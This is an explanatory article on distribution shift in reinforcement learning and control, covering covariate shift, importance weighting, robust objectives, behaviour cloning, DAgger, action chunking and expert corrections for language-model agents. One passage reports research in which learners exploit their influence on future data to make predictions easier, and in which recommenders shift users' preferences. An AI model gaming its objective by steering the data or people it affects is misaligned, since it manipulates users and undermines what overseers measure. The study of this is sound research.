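# Covariate shift and distributional robustness in reinforcement learning and control

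## What can change between training and deployment

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in which a machine-learning system learns and those in which people later use it. It matters especially in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, and in control engineering, where a controller regulates a physical process such as a motor or an aircraft. In both fields each decision affects what comes next, so a system can reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes as well as through changes in the world. Covariate shift is the narrow case in which some situations become more frequent and others less, while the correct response to each stays the same. Distributional robustness means preparing for the worst case within a stated range of conditions, rather than for one assumed set.

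### A policy in its environment

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

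A policy, written π, is a rule that chooses an action from what the system observes. The horizon T is the number of steps over which the policy acts, and the return is the total reward over those steps. The state distribution is how often each state occurs when a given policy runs in a given environment:

d(s) = (1/T) · Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s), with t running from 1 to T.

Suppose a warehouse cart follows a line on the floor. It has two states, on the line and off it, and two actions, drive straight and steer back. It earns a reward of 1 for each step on the line and 0 otherwise. Under its policy, the cart drifts off the line with probability 0.1 at each step and, once off, gets back with probability 0.9. It therefore spends about 90% of its time on the line, and its expected return over 100 steps, starting on the line, is 90.1.

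If the cart is moved to a warehouse with a polished floor, its wheels slip and the same steering returns it to the line with probability only 0.1. The long-run share of time on the line, d, then satisfies d = 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d), so d is one half. The expected return over 100 steps falls to 52.5, although the policy is unchanged. *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the generalisation gap as the expected return in the training environments minus that in the test environments. The cart's gap is 37.6.

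### The parts that can change

The polished floor altered one component of the interaction and left the others alone. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the components by factorising a single step, where o is the observation and r the reward:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

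A dynamics shift is a change in p(s′ | s, a), meaning that the same action in the same state now has different consequences. The slipping wheels are one example. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test bench for such changes, lists others, including altered gravity, wind, and a simulated robot whose torso lengthens from 0.3 to 0.5 units.

An observation shift changes p(o | s), what the system perceives in a given state. Noisy or delayed sensors can cause it, as can a camera knocked out of place. Such a shift can be hard to notice. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and whose camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so monitoring the images alone would not reveal the shift until the agent moved.

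In an action shift, the environment receives a different action from the one the policy chose. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) formalizes this with an adversary that either has a fixed probability of replacing the chosen action with its own or adds a disturbance to it. Authors differ on how to classify action shifts. Wibowo and colleagues count action noise as a dynamics shift because it appears to the policy as a change in how the environment responds. They classify changes in how a machine runs the policy, such as lower numerical precision, separately.

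A reward shift changes what counts as success. If the warehouse managers decide carts should now avoid the line, the best action in a given state can change even though the floor, sensors and motors stay the same. Gu and colleagues distinguish this from a corrupted reward signal, where the goal stays the same but the learner receives incorrect rewards.

Covariate shift can span several items on this list, because it is defined in terms of inputs and correct outputs rather than components. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. If x is the input and y is the correct output, covariate shift means that p(x) changes between training and use while p(y | x) stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals that treat different mixes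 of patients, although the relation between symptoms and disease is the same in both. For a policy, x is the state and y is the right action in that state.

A dynamics shift usually changes how often each state occurs, since the state distribution depends on the transition probabilities as well as on the policy. The cart went from spending 90% of its time on the line to 50%. Steering back is still the correct action whenever the cart is off the line, so a table of states and correct actions would show pure covariate shift. Other dynamics shifts also change the correct action. This would happen if the polished floor made it right to slow down before a bend, and the change could not be detected from state frequencies alone.

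A change in state frequencies can be harmful because real learners have limited data and limited models, and tend to make their errors in the states that training rarely visited. A policy that achieves the highest possible return from every state would remain optimal after such a change. Chen and colleagues note that every standard finite MDP has at least one such policy.

Resistance to one kind of change is also poor evidence of resistance to another. Wibowo and colleagues re-sorted published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for policies that act on camera images, by which component changed. On simulated robot-hand tasks, a training method called PIE-G had a success rate of about 86% in training, 60% under severe changes of colour, and 16% under a severe change of camera view. Another method, SGQN, had success rates of about 89%, 32% and 51% under the same conditions. Someone who ran only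 the colour tests would choose PIE-G, which would be the worse choice for a robot whose camera might move.

### Shift from outside and self-induced shift

Some shifts would happen whatever the system did. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. It contrasts this with shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. A news recommender that promotes inflammatory stories may attract users with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, which changes the mix of inputs. It may also change what a given user wants to read, so the correct recommendation for that user changes too. Statisticians call this concept shift. Self-induced shift can be desirable, as when an effective collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

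In control, self-induced shift often starts with a small mistake. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car trained on records of human driving, in which the previous action almost always predicts the current one. The car learns to repeat its previous action, so after braking by mistake it brakes again and drifts into situations that the human drivers never recorded.

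The cart can show the same effect on its original floor. Suppose the training records come from a human operator who stayed on the line 90% of the time, and the learned policy is worse at getting back to the line, so it spends half its time off it. The frequencies are exactly those of the polished floor, but the policy causes them, so a better model of the floor would not help. Training on the correct actions for states off the line would help. DAgger gets these by asking the expert to label the states the learner itself visits. Wibowo and colleagues would not call this case distributional shift, because no mechanism of the environment has changed. Much of the literature does, and uses the term "self-induced shift" to distinguish it from shift caused by a change in the environment.

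Whether a learner exploits its influence on later data can depend on details of training. Krueger and colleagues built a prediction task in which the best prediction for the current target is always zero, but predicting above 0.5 makes later targets easier to predict. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the predictor to reduce its current error, did not exploit this effect. High levels of exploitation could appear when the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best, even though the measure of success stayed the same.

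### Importance weighting

Suppose the cart's policy picks the wrong action in 1% of easy (on-line) states and 20% of hard (off-line) states. If 90% of the states in training are easy, the overall error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If only half are easy in deployment, the error rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%, even though the policy is no worse in any state. This is covariate shift in the strict sense, and it has a classical correction.

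Importance weighting recovers the 10.5% from training data. Write ℓ(x) for the error rate on input x. The average error in use is the left-hand side below, and multiplying and dividing by the training frequency gives the right-hand side:

Σ p_use(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ p_train(x) · [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] · ℓ(x)

The ratio in brackets is the weight, also called the density ratio. Easy states get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and hard states get 0.5/0.1, or 5. Of 1,000 training examples, 900 are easy, with 9 errors, and 100 are hard, with 20 errors, for an unweighted total of 29. The weighted total is 9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5, or about 105 in 1,000.

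The same weights can also be used in training. Call this policy A, and suppose the designer could instead have policy B, which errs on 4% of easy states and 8% of hard ones. A has the lower error rate on the raw training data, at 2.9% against 4.4% for B, but B has the lower rate on the weighted data, at 6.0% against 10.5% for A. The weights are useful here because the designer has to trade errors on easy states against errors on hard ones. A model flexible enough to be right in every state would remove that tradeoff.

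Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues proved a general version of this in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) for kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that runs from straight-line fits to very flexible curves. As data accumulate, the unweighted method converges to the best available approximation for the training inputs, and the weighted method converges to the best one for the test inputs. If the true function lies within the model class, these approximations are the same and the weights are unnecessary. Weighting also helps in choosing between models, because cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out training data, becomes biased under covariate shift. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a weighted version that corrects this bias.

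The correction works only if every input that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in training, a condition called overlap. If the training records had contained no hard states, the weight on those states would be infinite and the data would not show the 20% error rate. Spencer and colleagues distinguish imitation learning problems by whether this condition holds. Recorded demonstrations and a simulator can be enough if the expert visits every state the learner will reach and the ratio between their visit frequencies is bounded. If some states never appear in the demonstrations and the learner cannot match the expert exactly, it may need more input from the expert.

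Weighted error estimates are also unreliable when the training data contains few of the states that are common in deployment. Suppose hard states made up one in 1,000 training examples, so that their weight is 500. A sample of 1,000 then holds about one hard example, and the estimated error is near 0.5% if the policy got that example right and near 50% if it got it wrong. The true error is still 10.5%. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that the standard guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, and that this often fails in practice. The problem is worse for sequences, because the weight of a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios at each step. A ratio of only 1.2 per step grows to about 38 over 20 steps.

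One remedy, analysed by Gogolashvili and colleagues, is to clip the largest weights. Another, from the *Short Survey*, replaces the denominator of the ratio with a weighted average of the two distributions. With equal shares, the weight of 500 drops to just under 2. Both remedies improve stability but introduce some bias. In practice the designer usually also has to estimate the ratio, which adds another source of error.

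Reweighting the training data cannot correct for a change in the correct output for a given input. Weights change how much each training example counts but leave its output the same, so after a reward shift the cart would still learn the old goal, only with different emphasis across situations. Weights can help with target shift, where the distribution of outputs changes but the distribution of inputs given each output does not. This happens, for example, when a disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms as before. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) derives weights for this case that depend only on the output.

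Under self-induced shift, the designer needs the weights to train the policy, but computing the weights requires the distribution of states that the policy will visit in use. Spencer and colleagues avoid this problem by running each successive policy in a simulator to see which states it reaches.

### Three objectives

Importance weighting requires the designer to know the deployment conditions or be able to sample from them. Often the designer knows only that deployment conditions may differ from training, and has to decide what to optimise. J(π, M) denotes the expected return of policy π in environment M.

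- Average over the training distribution: maximise the mean of J(π, M) over the training environments, or simply J(π, M₀) if there is a single nominal model M₀.
- Average over a widened distribution: maximise the mean of J(π, M) over a deliberately broader range of environments.
- Worst case over an uncertainty set: maximise the smallest value of J(π, M) among all environments M in a chosen set U.

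Domain randomisation uses the widened average, training a robot across many varied versions of a simulator. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes the hope that the real world will be one more variation. The worst-case objective defines distributionally robust reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues take the worst case over an uncertainty set of all transition probabilities within a fixed distance of the nominal ones.

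The objectives can lead to different choices of policy even in the cart example. Suppose the share of easy states can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, with every value equally likely for the widened average, and we add a policy C that errs on 5.5% of the states of each kind.

| Policy | Error in training (90% easy) | Average error over the widened range | Worst error in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1% easy, 20% hard) | **2.9%** | 6.7% | 10.5% |
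| B (4% easy, 8% hard) | 4.4% | **5.2%** | 6.0% |
| C (5.5% easy, 5.5% hard) | 5.5% | 5.5% | **5.5%** |

Each objective selects a different policy. C protects against changing conditions, but if conditions never change, it makes almost twice as many errors as A. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, which compared the three approaches on one standard control problem. Worst-case design did best when data were scarce and the estimated model was rough. With plenty of data, it appeared overly cautious, while randomisation improved at the same optimal rate as using the single best estimate.

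The worst-case error rate also depends on the set of conditions the designer chose. If 80% of the states encountered in deployment are hard, which is outside the table's range, policy B errs 7.2% of the time, more than its listed worst case of 6.0%.

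## A car that learns to steer from a human driver

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Each recorded state is an input, and the expert's action in that state is the correct output. When a car learns to steer this way, the main danger is self-induced shift, because the learner makes mistakes that the human did not make, and these can take the car into states that the demonstrations don't cover.

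### Recordings without recoveries

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, an early neural network that steered a converted Chevy van using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels and only five hidden units. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to map each camera image to the driver's steering direction at that moment. The network could then steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

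Pomerleau saw that because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, the recordings contained no examples of how to get back there. To supply them, his software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each altered image, a simple steering model computed the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

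Such images help only with mistakes that the designer foresees and can simulate. One ALVINN network was trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. Pomerleau also reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network handled sharp curves poorly when the synthetic roads used in training curved less than the test road.

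Recording more of the same driving does not supply the missing examples. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) tested this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A human expert supplied the steering for each game image, and a linear controller learned to reproduce it. Training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because most of the laps were very similar and contained little about recovery.

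In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck right against an obstacle because the expert had never been in that position. Importance weighting cannot fix this, since there are no examples of these states to weight.

### The cost of one mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost caused by the learner's errors can grow with the square of the horizon T. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let eₜ be the probability that the learner's action at step t differs from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. Let ε be the average of eₜ over the T steps, so the sum is Tε. The quadratic bound then follows in a few lines.

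Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do, so it passes through the same states with the same frequencies. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ. After that mistake nothing is known about the learner's behaviour, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Hence

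extra cost ≤ Σₜ eₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ eₜ = T²ε.

If a learner has an error rate of 0.01 at every step and cannot undo a mistake, step t is bad whenever any of the first t actions was wrong, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing over a horizon of 100 steps gives an expected total of about 37 bad steps. If the learner is instead back on course at the next step, each mistake causes one bad step and the expected total is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

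| Horizon | Expected bad steps, no recovery | Expected bad steps, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

When the car cannot recover from a mistake, doubling a short horizon from 10 to 20 nearly quadruples the damage. The damage grows more slowly at long horizons only because almost every run has already failed.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 errors, one for every step of the run, which is worse than 37. A policy can reach this bound if it always errs at the first step and cannot recover, even if it would match the expert in the other 99 states along the expert's route. Its average error on the recordings is still one in a hundred, but it errs at every step when it drives. A low average error on the recordings is therefore weak evidence of good driving unless mistakes are reversible.

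### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed to collect the missing examples by letting the learner drive. DAgger (dataset aggregation) works as follows.

1. The expert drives, and the learner fits a first policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner's current policy drives, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those states.
4. The new pairs join the old ones in a single dataset, and the learner fits its next policy to all of it.
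5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, after which the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the simplest version, the expert's answers in step 3 don't affect the run in progress. A kart heading for the edge goes over it, and the dataset gains views of the approaching edge, each paired with the steering that would have saved the kart. The designer can also let the expert take some actions in early rounds, when the learner is so poor that it wastes time in useless states. In Mario, halving the expert's share each round raised the average distance travelled slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

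On the kart track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. The kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. With an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, which mixes each new policy with the old ones and picks among them at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where the only earlier decision that affected the input was the previous letter of the word. DAgger raised the share of correct characters in that test from 83.6% to 85.5%.

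The guarantee for DAgger comes from comparing the learner with the expert one step at a time. Imagine a run in which the learner drives for a while and then hands over to the expert for good. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected cost only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's average error rate is ε in the states that it visits itself, moving the handover from the start of the run to the end gives

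cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + u · T · ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 and a horizon of 100, the extra cost is at most 1 if u is 1, and at most 5 if u is 5, meaning the expert needs up to five steps' worth of cost to get back on course. If a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. DAgger can teach a kart to steer away from the edge, but it does not guarantee a bound smaller than T²ε when a single mistake is fatal.

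The remaining task is to find a policy with a low error rate in the states it produces, which is circular because those states depend on the policy. Ross and colleagues addressed this circularity with a result from online learning, the study of predictors that get new examples in each round. Over many rounds, a learner that refits to all past data in every round will have an average error close to that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If that average is low, at least one policy in the sequence must have a low error in the states it produced. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to u times the horizon, even with unlimited runs in each round.

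This loop is useful only if the expert can label any state the learner reaches, which a log of past driving cannot do. It also requires letting an unfinished policy drive, which is harmless in a game but may not be on a road. Researchers have since applied the same loop to language-model agents, where a bad run often does less harm.

The learner must also be able to represent good behaviour in all the states collected. The ε in DAgger's bound is an error rate over states that the learners visited, including those near the edge, and it can be larger than the ε of behaviour cloning. A linear controller might be able to match the expert in the middle of the track, but not in the middle and at the edge with the same policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this situation, in which no available policy matches the expert exactly, and proves efficiency results for methods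 in which the learner runs its own policy during training.

### Exact and approximate imitation

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how good a policy can become with a fixed number of demonstrations, and found that a longer horizon does not necessarily make the policy worse. Their learner minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the expert's action. The sum of this loss over a run measures how well the learner predicts the expert's whole sequence of choices.

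A simple case shows why a bound on the learner's error can be independent of the horizon. Suppose the expert's policy is one of a million candidates, all deterministic, and the learner keeps any candidate that reproduces every action in 1,000 demonstrations. A candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in more than 1.7% of runs reproduces all 1,000 demonstrations with probability below 0.983¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100 million. The chance that the learner keeps any such candidate is therefore at most about 4%, however long the runs are.

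Even if every departure ruins the entire run, the expected loss is at most 1.7% of the maximum total cost. For a horizon of 100, that is 1.7 bad steps, compared with 37 in the earlier example. The two figures are compatible because an error rate of 0.01 per step means a mistake in 63% of runs, and a policy that poor would almost certainly have failed to match the demonstrations. A longer demonstration contains more labels, so it rules out more wrong policies. The argument requires that the expert be among the candidate policies and that the number of candidates not grow with the horizon.

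It also requires exact agreement, which is realistic for moves in a board game or words in a text but not for a steering angle. If the expert turns the wheel by 3.20 degrees and the learner by 3.21, the step counts as a mistake. The error rate is then 1 at every step, and the bounds above guarantee nothing. It is more useful to measure the distance between the two actions, but a small distance can grow as the car drives on.

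Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that are stable when left alone, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. Suppose the car's deviation x from its path changes at each step to 0.5x + u, where u is the steering correction. With no correction, the deviation halves at each step. An expert who never leaves the path shows only that u is 0 when x is 0. The rule u = 0.6x fits the expert's recordings perfectly, but it multiplies any deviation by 1.1 at each step, so a deviation of 1 millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

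In this example, the learner could stay safe by never correcting. The proof rules that out by using two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would copy the expert poorly on the recorded states. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well must therefore amplify errors in at least one of the two systems.

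The result covers every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations, is not given the dynamics, and returns a policy of this simple kind. If the system is unstable without control, the exponential growth is unavoidable for any kind of policy. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning works when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path, a case the theorem does not cover.

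They also simulated a system similar to the one in their proof. Behaviour cloning with a standard network accumulated large errors. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point in stages, did better. Sending no control input produced larger errors at first but beat every learned policy in the long run, because the system damped disturbances by itself.

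### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Many robots that learn by imitation use action chunking. The policy looks once, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it looks again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that this prevents exponential growth of errors if the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough. They define stability by comparing two runs of the same system with different starting states x and x′ and different inputs u and u′:

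‖xₜ − xₜ′‖ ≤ C · ρᵗ⁻¹ · ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + C · Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ · ‖uₖ − uₖ′‖, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and k runs from 1 to t − 1.

The effect of each past difference shrinks over time. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a difference in the starting state shrinks to at most 35% of its original size after ten steps. In the steering example, the trouble was that the policy kept reacting wrongly to its own deviation. During a chunk the policy does not react, so the system's own damping has time to reduce the deviation. Zhang and colleagues note that many robot arms meet the stability condition in practice, because the learned policy only sets a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there.

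When the system is not stable by itself, no change to the policy is enough, and the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues proved that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations helps. The noise pushes the system slightly off the expert's path, so the data include the expert's responses there. Pomerleau's shifted images had the same purpose, but with added noise the off-course states are real and nobody has to compute the right response from geometry.

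The method also needs no repeated rounds with the expert. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, demonstrations with enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that use such rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise because the learner's early attempts were so poor that labels on the states it reached helped little.

It is less clear whether chunking works in practice for the reason Zhang and colleagues identified. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that it helps mainly because most imitation policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while a human demonstrator remembers what came before. If the human pauses before grasping a table leg, the policy cannot tell from two nearly identical frames how long the pause has lasted. A policy that chooses a new action at every step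 may then hover indefinitely, whereas one that commits to a chunk of actions gets past the pause.

They tested this with policies that predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before the next observation. On four simulated tasks with human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. When the demonstrations came from experts whose choices depended only on information available to the policy, carrying out one action at a time worked best. Carrying out actions in chunks helped again when a scripted expert for a furniture assembly task was given hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements.

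Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly on the same furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations from the scripted expert without hidden behaviour, executing four actions at a time worked best, which fits the explanation of Zhang and colleagues. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, more data only slightly changed the best number of actions to execute at a time. Three rounds of a variant of DAgger, in which a person demonstrates a correction from the point where a run went wrong, also had little effect on this number. Compounding error thus appears to be a reason for chunking mainly when data are scarce, although these tests covered a single task.

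In one conflicting result, Zhang and colleagues found that chunks still helped on a tool-hanging task where the expert had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the cause was the small training set or the expert's success rate of about 70%, since keeping only the successful runs can make the demonstrations depend on hidden information. They did not settle which explanation is right.

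If missing memory is the main problem, policies given more past frames should not need chunks, and in these experiments they did not. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations that included the hidden behaviours, policies given 12 to 20 frames and fewer than four actions between observations succeeded in up to 93.2% of runs. The best policy given two frames carried out six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, increasing the frames from two to eight raised the success rate and reduced the best number of actions between observations from eight to two.

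### Stopping when the dynamics change

All of these methods assume that the learner drives in the environment where the expert drove. If the dynamics shift, as they do when a robot moves from a simulator to hardware, the learner can reach unfamiliar states without making a mistake. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) therefore allows the learner to stop, an approach called selective imitation. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the expert's states in the new one. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, shows where good drivers went but not how they turned the wheel.

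A selective policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it should perform almost as well as the expert until it stops. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with all the policies that agree with the expert on every training example. It picks one to drive and a small set of others, called validators, to check it. The driving policy stops the first time a validator would take a different action. In familiar states, the training data have already ruled out most policies that would disagree, so stops are rare. In unfamiliar states, disagreement is a sign that the data are consistent with more than one action.

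The committee has to trigger a stop before the driving policy departs from the expert, although the expert's actions in the new environment are unknown. Goel and colleagues therefore guard against every candidate that could still be the expert. They proved that a committee of 20, drawn at random from a suitable distribution, is enough to keep late stops to an average of 5% of the recorded runs in the new environment, whichever candidate is the expert. This size does not depend on the horizon or the number of candidates. For policies that choose actions at random, small differences at each step are normal, so the algorithm adds up the differences along the run and stops when the total exceeds a budget.

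The experiments used an approximate version that hands control to an expert when it stops. Performance is measured in the changed environment, as the share of the gap between the unaided learner and the expert that the handover closed.

| Task | Change in the environment | Share of gap closed | Handovers under training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% of runs |
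| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the validators carefully mattered less than the theory might suggest. On four of the five tasks, a committee picked at random did about as well as SeqRejectron. The exception was the pendulum, where the random committee left 27% of the gap open when it could hand over in 5% of training runs, against 0.2% for SeqRejectron. The validators' ability to disagree at all mattered more. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, validators that had learned to disagree with the driving policy on the new states closed 51% of the gap, while plain copies trained on resampled data closed 16%.

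The approach requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, and these may not exist before deployment. It also sets no limit on how often the learner stops, so after a large shift the learner may stop in nearly every run. Handing over assumes that an expert is always available and can be called on without penalty, and it must happen early enough for the expert to recover. Disagreement is a useful signal only when the shift leads to unfamiliar states. With BipedalWalker's torque cut to 60%, or with added wind, the method closed only 11 to 14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start of a run, it closed none of the gap because the later states looked like those in training.

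## Language-model agents that repair software and call tools

A language-model agent alternates between writing text and using tools. In software repair, the model receives a bug report and a copy of the code. At each turn it writes its reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file, edit it or run a test, and a surrounding program executes the command and returns the result. A repair can take up to 80 turns, which gives the agent many chances to depart from what an expert would have done.

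### The history as the state

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the agent's state as everything it has read and written so far:

sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where x is the task, each a is a turn that the model wrote, and each o is the result that came back. A car that drifts and then returns to the middle of the lane sees much the same road as before. An agent that edits the wrong file and then undoes the edit restores the code, but the mistake stays in its history and can influence every later turn. The agent can even drift without making a mistake. As Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, points out, a different but reasonable approach also produces a history that the expert's demonstrations do not contain.

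*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. Its setting for files to ignore accepted a single string but rejected a list. The student, a model with 32 billion parameters, opened the right file early but then repeatedly read the same three files in 50-line pieces, and after 29 turns it still had not found the cause. By then its input consisted largely of its own file-reading commands, which probably made another one more likely. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then took over with the same history. It read two more pieces, wrote a script that reproduced the error, and fixed the bug.

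To measure drift, Lauffer and colleagues ran the students and the expert 50 times each on ten randomly chosen problems. A separate model converted the history at each turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers, with similar texts close together. They fitted a Gaussian to each group of vectors and computed the Fréchet distance, which grows as two distributions differ more in centre or spread. The distance between student and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that, although both students had learned by imitating the expert. The 7B and 32B students drifted by similar amounts. Each fit used only ten runs, far too few to estimate a distribution in 4,096 dimensions reliably, so the absolute values mean little. But the distance between two samples of expert runs stayed low, so the growth is not just due to runs spreading out over time.

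In some tasks, the designer can leave out the agent's history. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write testbenches, programs that exercise a chip design in simulation. A 30B model's pass rate was 63.9% when it was given only its latest testbench and the simulator's response, and 59.5% when it was given all earlier attempts. For a 4B model the difference was negligible. The gain may come partly from shorter inputs, which models generally handle better. It also depends on the latest testbench containing whatever was useful in the earlier ones. A repair agent has no such compact summary, because it needs to remember which files it has read and what it found there.

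### Handing over to the expert partway

Lauffer gives two reasons why plain DAgger, which requires an expert label for every state, is awkward for language-model agents. Unit tests can check a finished repair but not a single suggested action, and the expert has to reprocess the long history at each step instead of reusing its earlier computation. On-policy expert corrections avoid both problems by switching from the student model to the expert only once per rollout.

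1. The student starts the task and works for a random number of turns, from 0 to 30.
2. The expert inherits the history, rewritten in its own format but with no hint that another model produced it, and finishes the task.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the repaired code passes all the unit tests.
4. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns stay in the input, but a mask excludes them from the loss, so it does not learn to repeat them.

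After the switch, the expert's choices increasingly determine the states, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies. Lauffer and colleagues also ran only one round of data collection, so the recorded histories became less typical of the student as it learned.

The method was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects with hidden tests for each repair. Compared with behaviour cloning, it raised the share of solved tasks by a relative 14% for the 7B student and 13% for the 32B student. The larger student solved 39.0% of tasks when trained on 961 corrections and 961 full demonstrations, and 34.4% when trained on 2,000 full demonstrations, a difference of 23 tasks. The best result, 40.0%, came from training on 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations.

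The mask was essential for the 32B student. Without it, the student scored 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% it had reached before this training. Training the 32B student only on its own successful runs made it much worse. The 7B student scored the same with or without the mask.

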